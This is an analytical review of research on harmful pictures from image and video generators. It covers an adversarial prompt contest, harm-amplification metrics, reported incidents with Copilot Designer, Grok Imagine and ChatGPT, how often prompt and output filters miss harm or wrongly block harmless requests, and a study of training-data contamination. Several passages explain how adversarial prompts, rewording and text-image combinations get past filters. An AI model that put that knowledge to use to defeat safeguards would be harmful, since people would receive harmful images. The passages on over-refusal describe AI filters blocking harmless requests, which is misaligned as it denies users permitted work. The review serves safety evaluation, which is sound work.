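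A better prompt filter might have helped with the 504 prompts that passed the classifiers but not the raters, since people could see the problem in the words. A prompt filter had little to catch in the 657 prompts that passed both. When one of those led to a harmful picture, the generator had produced it and any output filter in use had missed it. The systems had some filtering, but the contest did not test them with it switched off.

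Many of the safe prompts were not ordinary requests. Participants said they had used no particular trick in only half of the submissions. In others, they described something that looks like blood, so a model that drew a convincing red puddle arguably followed the prompt. Other cases were closer to ordinary use. Prompts that mentioned the beach or the ocean sometimes led to nudity, and the words most closely associated with sexual pictures were mostly artists' names and digital art terms.

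The raters also agreed with participants much more about some harms than others. Participants labelled 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three raters applied that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 pictures as stereotypes, but at least three raters applied that label to only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. A measured rate of unrequested stereotypes would therefore depend heavily on who rated the pictures.

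A tester could take the 657 prompts in the collection that both raters and classifiers considered safe, remove those that hint at harm, and run the rest on current models without filters, using many seeds. This would show how often each prompt produces a harmful output, but the average would still apply only to prompts that people chose because they had produced one.

### When the picture is more harmful than the prompt

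Google researchers have tried to measure how much harm a model adds. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give both the prompt $t$ and the picture $i$ a harm score $H$, and say that the model has amplified harm if

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a margin that each developer chooses. By this definition, a violent prompt can also be amplified if the picture is violent enough. To test ordinary requests, a tester would have to consider only the prompts with the lowest harm scores.

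A text classifier and an image classifier may use different scales, so a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from the other. Hao and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this problem.

The first compares each picture with pictures from similar prompts. The team ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 without filters on 497,157 prompts from people testing AI products, making four pictures for each. They sorted the prompts into five groups by harm score and found the score that 95% of the pictures in each group fell below. They then fitted a straight line to these five values and counted any picture that scored above the line as amplified.

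This method can't measure how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself amplifies harm, because the threshold picks out roughly the top 5% of its pictures, however harmful they are overall. The method could show whether a second model is better or worse if both models used the same prompts and the threshold stayed fixed.

The second method divides both scales into five equal bands and counts a picture as amplified if it falls in a higher band than its prompt. It needs no large dataset, but it assumes that the two classifiers' scales match. It can also count a small rise, such as 0.19 to 0.21, and miss a larger one, such as 0.21 to 0.39, because only the first crosses a band boundary.

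The third method uses CLIP to measure how close the prompt and the picture each are to a list of 15 harmful words. It counts the picture as amplified if the picture is closer to those words than the prompt is by a chosen margin.

Hao and colleagues tested all three methods on 1,125 prompt-picture pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They counted a pair as truly amplified if a larger share of raters found harm in the picture than in the prompt. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were truly amplified, and recall is the share of truly amplified pairs that the method flagged.

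| Method | Sexual, precision | Sexual, recall | Violent, precision | Violent, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar prompts | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.460 | 0.831 |
| Five bands | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| CLIP | 0.585 | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.566 |

The first two methods work well for sexual content. For violence, the first method is wrong more often than right, and the second misses almost half the cases. CLIP's results are slightly inflated because the team chose its margin using the same pairs they tested it on. All three methods would be less precise on ordinary requests, where amplified harm is much rarer than in a collection of failures.

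The researchers also looked for the words that caused the harmful content in two examples. One prompt asked for a person letting out frustration, and the picture contained spattered blood. A technique that links words to areas of the picture traced the blood mainly to the word for frustration. The other prompt named only a man's race and sexual orientation, and the model drew him shirtless. With the same seed, changing his race made little difference, but changing his sexual orientation made the pictures much less sexual.

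Two examples are too few to show how common such associations are. A prompt filter is the wrong remedy for the second, because blocking words for sexual orientation would prevent gay users from requesting ordinary pictures of people like themselves. The developer has to change the model or check the finished picture.

### Are women sexualised without being asked for?

In the prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, Hao and colleagues found that images were more sexual than their prompts significantly more often when they showed mostly women than when they showed mostly men. They found no significant difference for violence. But participants had picked these images because they were harmful, and if more of them looked for sexual images of women than of men, that could have created or widened the gap.

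*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in image models, found contrary evidence. Participants rated pictures of women, men and non-binary people made from positive, neutral and negative prompts. They rated pictures of women from neutral prompts significantly lower for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and tended to see them as less sexualised.

The two findings can both be true. A model could produce unremarkable pictures of women for most neutral prompts and still sexualise women more often than men in the few cases that go wrong. Those cases would barely change the average ratings but would make up nearly all of a collection of failures. Neither study measures how often a neutral request for a picture of a woman returns a sexual one.

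*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) provides prompts that could help test whether a model sexualises people in response to ordinary requests. The prompts ask for full-length photographs of people and vary the gender, the race and an everyday setting or object, with 20 settings in all. A tester can change only the word for gender, so any consistent difference in the results comes from how the model treats that word. A few settings, such as a bed, may themselves suggest something sexual, so the tester should report results for each setting as well as overall. If sexualised pictures are rare, the tester would also need many seeds per prompt.

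### Three reported cases

News reports can show that a problem exists, but they rarely include how many harmless pictures the generator produced before the harmful one. They are also usually about hosted services, where outsiders can't switch the filters off.

In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Copilot Designer, the company's image service, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Among other things, he said that a plain request for a picture of a road accident could return one that included a sexualised woman. Microsoft then blocked some of the requests that had produced problematic images.

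If his account is right, the accident pictures are consistent with a tendency in the model itself, because nothing in the request was sexual. The output filter let them through, but it may not have been designed to block images of clothed women in suggestive poses. Blocking particular requests doesn't remove the model's association between accidents and such images, so another description of an accident could still produce them.

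Microsoft could test this explanation by running the accident request and similar requests for harmless street scenes thousands of times with the filters off. It would also have to check the text that reached the generator, because some services rewrite prompts before generating images, and the rewriting could have introduced the sexual element.

In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge tried Grok Imagine, an image and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI. The reporter requested pictures of a famous singer at a festival, then used a preset called "spicy" to turn one into a video. The video showed the singer undressing, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

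The written request was ordinary, but the preset was sexually suggestive, so the request as a whole was borderline. Most likely, the preset steered the generator towards nudity and no filter blocked its use on a real person. If so, the output was largely the result of a fault in the product's design, and is weak evidence about what the model does without such steering.

Animating the same pictures of invented adults of both sexes with every preset would help show whether nudity comes from the preset or the model. If nudity appeared only with the "spicy" preset, the preset would be the cause. If it also appeared with the normal one, the model would be producing it unprompted. If women were undressed more often than men under the same preset, the model would be adding to the preset's instruction.

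The third case, from June 2026, is the most disputed. Mindgard, which sells AI security products, reported that ChatGPT produced graphic and disturbing pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had attached. The company described the pictures as spontaneous. Critics replied that the request hinted that the missing photograph was objectionable, and that some later versions of the request openly described it as violent. Defenders pointed out that the first version did not say what kind of content to expect. At least one person who tried to reproduce the result could not.

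The later versions were close to direct requests, so they provide little evidence about harmful outputs that users didn't ask for. The first version was borderline, because an apology for a picture's content could refer to anything from an embarrassing snapshot to a corpse. If the pictures were as graphic as Mindgard reported, the generator could draw them and ChatGPT's output filter failed to stop them. It is unclear how much the hint contributed.

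OpenAI could answer this by turning off the filters and running four versions of the request several hundred times each: with and without an attached photograph, and with and without the hint. If gore appeared only when the request contained the hint, the model was adding what the user had suggested. If gore also appeared with neither the photograph nor the hint, Mindgard's description would be largely right. If 300 runs without the hint produced no gore, the rate for that request would probably be below 1%, but rare failures could still occur in a service with millions of users.

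## What filters stop and what they miss

A filter can remove most of a model's harmful output or hardly any of it, depending on the filter and the kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues measured this by running Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD 1.4) on the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt with no filters, with each of four filters, and with all four together. A keyword list and a text classifier checked the prompts, while Q16 and a classifier for sexual images checked the pictures. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures was harmful and got through.

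| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Q16 | Sexual-image classifier | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 0.976 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.834 | 0.172 | 0.000 |
| Bloody content | 0.676 | 0.116 | 0.261 | 0.180 | 0.670 | 0.112 |
| Drug crime | 0.741 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.247 | 0.726 | 0.010 |
| Logos | 0.737 | 0.023 | 0.627 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.023 |
| Political figures | 0.914 | 0.178 | 0.307 | 0.757 | 0.912 | 0.177 |
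| Average of all 14 | 0.790 | 0.119 | 0.247 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.089 |

(The paper prints 0.170 as the text classifier's average, but the scores in that row average 0.247.)

Compared with the unfiltered model, the keyword list removed 85% of the successes, the text classifier 69%, Q16 35% and the sexual-image classifier 16%.

The same paper also reports averages for a sample of 700 unaltered prompts, 50 from each category. They are 0.02 for the keyword list, 0.19 for the text classifier, 0.47 for Q16 and 0.67 for the sexual-image classifier. The paper gives no unfiltered rate for this sample, so subtracting these figures from 0.790 would be a mistake, and a large one for the keyword list. At the keyword list's full-set rate of 11.9%, about 83 of the 700 prompts should have succeeded, but only 17 did. Zhang and colleagues describe the sample as random, and both averages weight the 14 categories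 equally, so neither chance nor the mix of categories explains the gap.

### Why the keyword list did so well

Zhang and colleagues built the keyword list from the prompts they tested it on, which gave it an unfair advantage. GPT-4o picked out the key words in each prompt, and for most categories the team kept the 20 or so most frequent. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they listed every name that appeared in the prompts. A list made this way will do worse on new prompts.

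It would also block many harmless prompts. The list includes "clown", "cash" and "store", so it could reject prompts for a birthday party or a shop window. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of the filters on harmless prompts.

Their results for the list are also inconsistent. In a separate check, the list flagged 92.9% of the prompts, so at most 7.1% should have been able to produce a harmful picture, but 11.9% did in the filter test. The two tests may have used different versions of the list or matched words differently.

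Zhang and colleagues conclude that harm is generally easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture. That may be true of their prompts, which language models had rewritten to make the harm explicit, but it can't be true of ordinary requests, where the prompt contains no harm to recognise.

The scoring rule also favours prompt filters, which stop both pictures with one decision, while an output filter has to catch each harmful picture separately. If both pictures for a prompt are harmful and the output filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 36% of the time.

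Each output filter also did better than its average on the content it targets. The sexual-image classifier removed 82% of the successes for explicit pornography and less than 1% for bloody content. Q16 removed 73% of the successes for bloody content and 15% for pornography. Neither filter was designed to detect logos, and neither removed many of the successes for them.

Combining all four filters left 0.089, only three percentage points less than the keyword list alone. If each filter's misses had been independent of the others', the combination would have left about 0.02. But the filters tended to miss the same things, especially disturbing pictures that don't fit a familiar type of horror. For those pictures, the combination left 0.262.

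Leng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer models, using one image detector as the output filter. On their long prompts, the filter lowered the share of unsafe images from 28.0% to 19.0% for SD3.5 Large and from 61.3% to 44.3% for Janus Pro. TokenFlow's share stayed at 30.0%. They say elsewhere that TokenFlow can't produce explicit images, so a detector that mainly recognises sexual content would have had little to catch. A filter's measured performance therefore depends on the generator as well as the prompts.

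### The cost to harmless requests

A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score of zero in the tests above, so a tester also has to measure false blocking, the share of harmless requests or pictures that the filter stops. Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters on 5,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 of them designed to get past filters, and on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
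|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation tool | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| NSFW text classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. A filter that blocked 54.8% of all prompts at random would catch 54.8% of the harmful ones, so much of GPT-4o's high catch rate comes from blocking so many prompts. With a few worked examples in its instructions, it blocked only 28.7% of the harmless prompts and still caught 86.7% of the harmful ones. Error rates therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a tester should report both.

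The word list caught only 15.6%, compared with 92.9% for the list that Zhang and colleagues made from their own test prompts. The prompt sets differ, but the gap suggests that a keyword filter's score on familiar prompts is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The text classifier in this test is probably the one that did well with SD 1.4. If so, its success there could come with blocking about one harmless request in seven.

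The cost depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful, and the filters perform as they did in this test:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 8,400 | about 1,600 | about 136,000 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | about 4,400 | about 5,600 | about 1,400 |

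With GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, 94% of the blocked requests would be harmless. OpenAI's tool would lower that share to 24%, but would let more than half of the harmful requests reach the generator. A service with a strong output filter might prefer OpenAI's tool, since the output filter could catch what the prompt filter misses.

The overall scores also depend on what the tester counts as harmful. OpenAI's tool caught 69.7% of sexual prompts but only 5.1% of copyright-infringing prompts. A service that allows fan art would not want the tool to catch the rest of the copyright prompts.

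Jin and colleagues tested output filters on about 5,400 harmful and 6,000 harmless AI-generated pictures. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones, a far better balance than with prompts. Q16 caught 41.0% and wrongly flagged 6.4%. GPT-4o's results are some evidence against the idea that prompts are easier to judge than pictures. The picture test may have been easier, though, because people had reviewed the pictures and kept only some, which could have removed doubtful cases.

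OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 4.0% of the harmful pictures, which is hard to reconcile with Leng and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with human reviewers on 89.2% of a sample. Different versions, thresholds or categories of harm could explain some of the gap. Until someone explains it, testers who want to use the tool as a filter or a judge should first check it on pictures from the model under test.

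### Harm that no single input contains

Video generators that accept a starting image are harder to filter because the harm can come from the combination of image and text. Ma and colleagues tested two separate guardrails on the 392 image-text pairs in SafeGen-Bench, using Llama Guard to check the text and LLaVA-Guard to check the starting image. In seven of the ten categories, the guardrails failed about 80% of the time.

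The guardrails did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the harm is often explicit in the text, and the text guardrail was the more effective of the two. Even so, the reported success rate was only 0.35 for self-harm, so about two in three cases still got through, and it was zero for misinformation.

One of the benchmark's examples is a video of a phone smoking and exploding, which could spread a false claim about a real product. The table shows why separate checks struggle with a case like this.

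| Starting image | Text: "It turns slowly" | Text: "Smoke rises from it" |
|---|---|---|
| A saucepan | Harmless | Harmless |
| A phone with a visible brand | Harmless | False evidence of a dangerous fault |

To stop the harmful video, a text filter would have to block the request for smoke, which would also block the saucepan video. An image filter would have to block the phone, so it would also stop the video of the phone turning. Separate text and image filters cannot block only the harmful combination, however accurate each one is. A filter that examines the text and image together could, as could an output filter that checks the finished video.

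The 80% mixes combinations that separate checks can't catch with cases that these particular guardrails missed. Ma and colleagues describe both inputs as harmless in most of their published examples, but the self-harm text is an instruction for the hands in the picture to stab their owner, which is plainly harmful without the picture. A better text filter should catch that. Using Llama Guard may also have lowered the scores, since it was designed for chatbot conversations. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the 5,750 harmful prompts.

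Text alone can lead to a similar problem. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, use "temporally emergent risk" for cases where a harmless-looking prompt produces a video that turns harmful as it unfolds. Their example is a heated argument in a car park, which may end in a fight because the generator has to invent what happens next. Image models also add gore and nudity that nobody requested, so *TrajShield* goes too far in arguing that still images carry no equivalent risk because everything relevant is in the prompt.

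An output filter can catch the fight, but only after the service has spent the compute to generate the video. Zou and colleagues have a language model predict the beginning, middle and end of the scene, then rewrite the prompt if the prediction looks unsafe. This again risks interfering with harmless prompts, because most arguments don't end in a fight and a film-maker may want one that stays verbal.

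Rewording a harmful request can also raise the share that filters miss.

### What OpenAI's figures show

Outsiders can't switch off a hosted service's filters, so they depend on the developer to compare results with and without them. OpenAI (2025) published such a comparison for 4o image generation, which it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The figures appear to measure how often the system avoided unsafe results and how often it accepted requests it should have accepted.

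| Safeguards in use | Avoided unsafe result | Avoided needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 97.5% | 83.0% |

Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% and raised needless refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. In a thousand prompts of each kind, that means 6 fewer unsafe results and 69 more needless refusals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which results the refusals prevented. Preventing six sexual images of real people might justify 69 needless refusals, but preventing six cartoon fights probably would not. The comparison has no row with every safeguard off, so it doesn't show how much the prompt and output blocking achieved.

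OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes checks before and after generation, like those for version 2.5. OpenAI tested them with and without a "thinking" mode, which uses reasoning and tools to improve the picture. It tested the checks together, so the results can't show what removing one layer would do.

The results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 do allow a rough limit on what the filters missed. With the Sunburst model, OpenAI reported that the filters blocked 21.9% of the prompts and that 1.09% ended in an unsafe picture. Even if every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe picture, the filters missed

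$$\frac{1.09}{1.09+21.9}\approx 4.7\%$$

of the harm. If only half of the blocked prompts would have done so, the filters missed about 9%. The true figure is therefore at least 4.7%, assuming that the judge scored the pictures correctly.

The other 77.0% of prompts ended in a safe picture, although OpenAI had designed them to produce a violation. Blocking can't explain those results, because the filters let both the prompt and the picture through. The generator may have avoided the harm because of its training, or the chat model may have softened the request before passing it on. Some prompts may also have been less provocative than OpenAI intended. Running the generator on the exact text it received, with the filters off, would help separate these explanations. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6, so these figures are not for the latest version.)

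For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes checks on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. Transcripts can reveal a threat or a slur that no frame shows. A scene description could record the order of events, which a frame-by-frame check misses, but only if the program that writes it interprets the action correctly.

### When the user decides whether to filter

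Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out any of these filters, so a filter's measured performance applies only to copies that include it.

SD 1.4 shows how much this matters. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, the harmful share was 0.790 without filters and 0.089 with all four. Suppose that 90% of such requests go to copies with all four filters and 10% go to copies with none. The overall share is

$$0.9\times0.089 + 0.1\times0.790 \approx 0.159$$

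Half of the remaining harm comes from the unfiltered tenth. Perfect filters would lower the total only to 0.079.

The real split is probably worse, because people who want harmful pictures have the most reason to remove the filters. If 90% of the harmful requests went to unfiltered copies, the overall share would be 0.72, almost as high as with no filters anywhere. Only measures that change the model itself, such as concept erasure, would affect the unfiltered copies.

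Filters still help people who don't want harmful pictures. A website that offers an open-weight model to the public can run filters for all its visitors, and a person making ordinary requests at home has little reason to switch off an output filter that catches unexpected gore, unless it also blocks harmless pictures. Someone whose pictures of a birthday clown keep getting rejected can delete the filter, but then they lose its protection against gore too.

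## Tracing the tendency to training data and the text encoder

If a model with no filter turns a request into a harmful picture, two of its trained parts could be responsible. The generator is trained on a collection of images. The text encoder, which often comes ready-made from another developer, is trained separately on text or captioned images.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues blamed unfiltered web training data for inappropriate generated images and created the I2P prompts to measure the problem. Testing a finished model can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what the same model would have produced after training on cleaner images. Friedrich and colleagues made that comparison in *No Safe Dose* by training one model many times on different image collections.

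### One model, seven training sets

The model is PRX, a flow model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its text encoder is T5-Gemma, a Google language model that the team left unchanged. For training, the team combined public collections of images generated by FLUX and the commercial generator Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a classifier that four of the paper's five authors had helped build, flagged about 96,000 of the 7.94 million images as unsafe.

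The contamination rate is the unsafe share of the training images:

$$p = \frac{U}{N}$$

where $U$ is the number of unsafe images and $N$ is the total. The team lowered $p$ by removing flagged images and raised it by repeating them. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings, then drew one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were "adversarial", with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories of harm. "Adversarial" here means intended to produce an unsafe picture, not to evade a filter, since the models had none.

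| Contamination rate | Training images | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% |
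| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% |

More contamination in the training data led to more unsafe pictures, but only for adversarial prompts. For harmless prompts, the rate stayed at about 1%.

The effect of removing the flagged images is unlikely to be due to chance. The team retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with four more training seeds and tested each with several generation seeds. Excluding the row and column that look like a copying error, the filtered models averaged 17.9% and the unfiltered ones 21.7%. The highest filtered result, 20.1%, was below the lowest unfiltered result, 20.8%.

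The first few unsafe images per hundred do most of the damage. Going from 0% to 1.2% contamination added four percentage points of unsafe outputs, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer who cuts contamination from 10% to 5% may therefore see almost no improvement. Friedrich and colleagues describe this levelling off with a curve:

$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta\,\frac{p^n}{E^n + p^n}$$

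Here $q_0$ is the unsafe rate at zero contamination (16.6%), $\Delta$ is the most that contamination can add (10.6 points), $E$ is the contamination rate that adds half of that (1.2%), and $n$ sets the steepness (1.16). According to the curve, the unsafe rate would never exceed about 27%, no matter how contaminated the data is.

The curve's good fit is weak evidence for it, because it has four adjustable parameters and the seven training sets have only four different contamination rates, so it can pass through the average result at each rate. A later run at 0.6% contamination is a better check. The curve predicts 3.3 points more unsafe outputs than at 0%, and the team measured 2.7 points more on a sample of 4,000 prompts, a difference well within chance. Nobody has tested the ceiling with contamination above 9.6%.

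The paper's estimate that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts comes from comparing the 0% model with the 5% model, but the team created the 5% dataset by repeating unsafe images. The reduction was smaller, about 20%, at the 1.2% that the original collection contained, where filtering lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%.

### Proportion, number and repetition

A dataset with a higher proportion of unsafe images usually also contains more of them, so the team matched some datasets on one and varied the other. Mixing the same 96,000 unsafe images into 7.9 million images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs, and mixing them into one million led to 26.2%, so the number of unsafe images can't be all that matters. Cutting the number from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping the proportion at 1.2% changed the result by less than a percentage point, which could be chance.

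These comparisons don't separate the effect of proportion from the effect of repeated exposure. *Dose-Response C1 (8M-0%) (Seed 789)*, the model card the team published under the account name anonym371, says that a training run shows the model about 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. Each picture is therefore repeated more often when the dataset is smaller.

| Contamination rate | Training images | Different unsafe images | Average showings of each | Total unsafe showings | Unsafe outputs |
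|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 3 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 26 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 | 256 | 310,000 | 23.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 96,000 | 26 | 2.5 million | 26.4% |

When training length is fixed, the proportion of unsafe images determines the total number of times unsafe images are shown. Unsafe images made up a larger share of those shown to the 26.2% model than to the 20.6% model, but each one was also shown about eight times as often. Either difference could explain the result.

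The current version of the paper adds a run that varies total exposure to unsafe examples while keeping the contamination rate fixed. The team trained a model on data with 0.6% contamination for 200,000 steps, twice the usual length, so that it was shown unsafe examples as many times as the 1.2% model. Its unsafe rate stayed within half a percentage point of 18.4% throughout the extra training and ended at 18.8%. The 1.2% model's unsafe rate on the same 4,000 prompts was 20.0%.

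This suggests that proportion matters more than exposure, but the evidence is weak. The run used one seed, and chance could produce a gap of 1.2 points. Improvement in the pictures from longer training could also have hidden a rise caused by exposure. In every model, the unsafe rate fell during the first 100,000 steps as the pictures improved. Training a model with 0% contamination for the same 200,000 steps would show whether this happened. The evidence supports the claim about proportion only for a fixed amount of training, and Friedrich and colleagues now limit their claim to that.

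Filtering the training images reduced unsafe outputs for both large and smaller collections. The rate fell from 20.6% to 16.6% with about eight million images, and from 21.5% to 15.3% with about one million, although in the second case the filtered set was somewhat smaller.

The model trained on 100,000 images is an exception. Its unsafe rate was clearly higher than that of models trained on larger sets with the same proportion of unsafe images. Its pictures were also much less varied, and it had been trained on each unsafe image about 256 times. The experiment can't show which of these raised the rate.

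### Which kinds of harm depend on the training images

Filtering affected some kinds of harm much more than others. The table shows six of LlavaGuard's nine categories, with outputs as a share of all 10,000 pictures.

| Category | Share of flagged training images | Outputs at 0% | Outputs at 1.2% | Outputs at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
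| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

As contamination rose from 0% to 1.2%, nudity accounted for 45% of the increase in unsafe outputs but only 28% of the flagged images. Weapons and drugs accounted for 20% of the increase and 38% of the flagged images. A model can probably learn what a knife or a bottle of pills looks like from unflagged images, but few of those show a naked body. A developer with limited time would therefore reduce unsafe outputs more by removing images of nudity than by removing images of weapons.

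Training images may affect hate and self-harm outputs as strongly as they affect nudity when there are enough examples. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that training images barely affect these two categories, perhaps because they depend more on context than on appearance, but their own figures make this doubtful. The original collection had only about 200 self-harm images, so removing them could hardly have changed much. When the team repeated unsafe images to raise their share to 9.6%, it gave rare categories extra weight, and the rates for hate and self-harm both more than doubled.

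### The unsafe pictures that remain

Contamination explains only part of the unsafe output. With no flagged images in its training data, the model still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. To test whether these came from the choice of filter or the synthetic images, the team built other "clean" training sets.

| Clean training set | Images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
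| Passed by LlavaGuard, smaller sample | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Passed by all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Passed by all four classifiers, smaller sample | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real photographs passed by LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed could explain some of the remainder. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed. The paper calls this far too little to account for the unsafe outputs, and it is too little to explain the whole remainder. But the paper also found that 1.2% contamination added four points, so the missed images could account for a few points.

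The strictest filter kept an image only if all four classifiers passed it. This removed almost 15% of the images that LlavaGuard had accepted, but the unsafe rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. That drop is uncertain, because changing the training seed can shift a filtered model's result by more than three points. Any unsafe training images behind the remaining 13.6% must have passed all four classifiers.

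False alarms in scoring the outputs may also explain some of the remainder. They are rare for harmless prompts but probably more common for adversarial ones, which produce more doubtful cases, such as a soldier holding a rifle or a person in torn clothing. False alarms seem unlikely to explain the whole remainder, because each of the four classifiers flagged at least 9.2% of the filtered model's pictures. People would have to review a sample of the flagged pictures to find out how much false alarms explain.

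Training on real photographs made the problem worse. The team selected about 1.5 million photographs from web collections, removed the 0.94% that LlavaGuard flagged, and trained a model on the rest. It produced unsafe pictures for 23.1% of the prompts, which is higher than any result from the models trained on filtered synthetic images, so an unlucky random seed probably doesn't explain the difference.

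The paper doesn't establish why. FLUX and Midjourney may rarely produce scenes that are almost harmful, which would leave fewer of them in the synthetic collections. Training on photographs may also make injuries look more realistic, so that a classifier recognises them more easily. The team didn't train a model on the unfiltered photographs, so the paper doesn't measure how much filtering reduces harm for a model trained on real web images, which is what most developers would want to know.

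### What the text encoder contributes

The two versions of *No Safe Dose* explain the remainder differently. In the first, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues called it irreducible and said it came from the text encoder's training. The encoder, T5-Gemma, had learned from huge amounts of web text before the team used it, and filtering the images did not change that.

Their evidence came from replacing the text encoder. They retrained the model with CLIP and, separately, with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to remove unsafe concepts.

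| Text encoder | Flagged images removed | Flagged images kept |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The paper's reported 42% reduction in the remainder with SafeCLIP is relative to T5-Gemma, a different kind of encoder. Compared with ordinary CLIP, which has the same design as SafeCLIP, the reduction is 35%, from 14.7% to 9.6%.

Changing the encoder and filtering the images seem to work largely independently. Compared with using CLIP and keeping the flagged images, filtering alone lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points, switching to SafeCLIP alone lowered it by 5.5, and doing both lowered it by 8.9, almost the sum of the separate reductions. A developer training a new model can therefore benefit from doing both, but has to choose the encoder before training begins.

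The SafeCLIP result doesn't prove that the encoder was the source of the harm. Nine in ten of the prompts were requests for unsafe content or were meant to produce it, and the encoder passes that meaning to the generator. If it passes on less of the meaning, the pictures will be less harmful, even if the ability to draw harmful content comes entirely from the generator.

In the current version, the team tried to remove the unsafe meaning from T5-Gemma's output directly. The list of numbers that an encoder produces for each piece of a prompt can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team averaged the points for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the line from the safe average to the unsafe one as the "unsafe direction". If $\hat v$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the team replaced each encoded piece $e$ with

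$$e' = e - (e\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

which removes whatever part of $e$ points along $\hat v$ and leaves the rest alone. The model then drew 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts.

| Change to the encoder's output | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Unsafe direction removed | 16.8% |
| Random direction removed | 15.4% |

Removing the unsafe direction didn't reduce the unsafe outputs. One likely reason is that the direction captures only what unsafe prompts have in common on average. The generator needs different lists of numbers for a rifle and a naked person to draw different pictures. Removing what those lists share leaves most of what makes one a request for a rifle and the other a request for nudity. SafeCLIP's training changed the whole encoder, so it could alter those individual meanings.

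After this result, Friedrich and colleagues dropped the claim that the remainder comes from the encoder and now point to the generator. An appendix table still labels the 16.6% as the "text encoder baseline". The revised account is an improvement, but the new test rules out only the idea that a single direction in the encoder's output carries the harm. It doesn't show that the generator is responsible, because the encoder could still carry the harm in a more complicated form, as the SafeCLIP result suggests.

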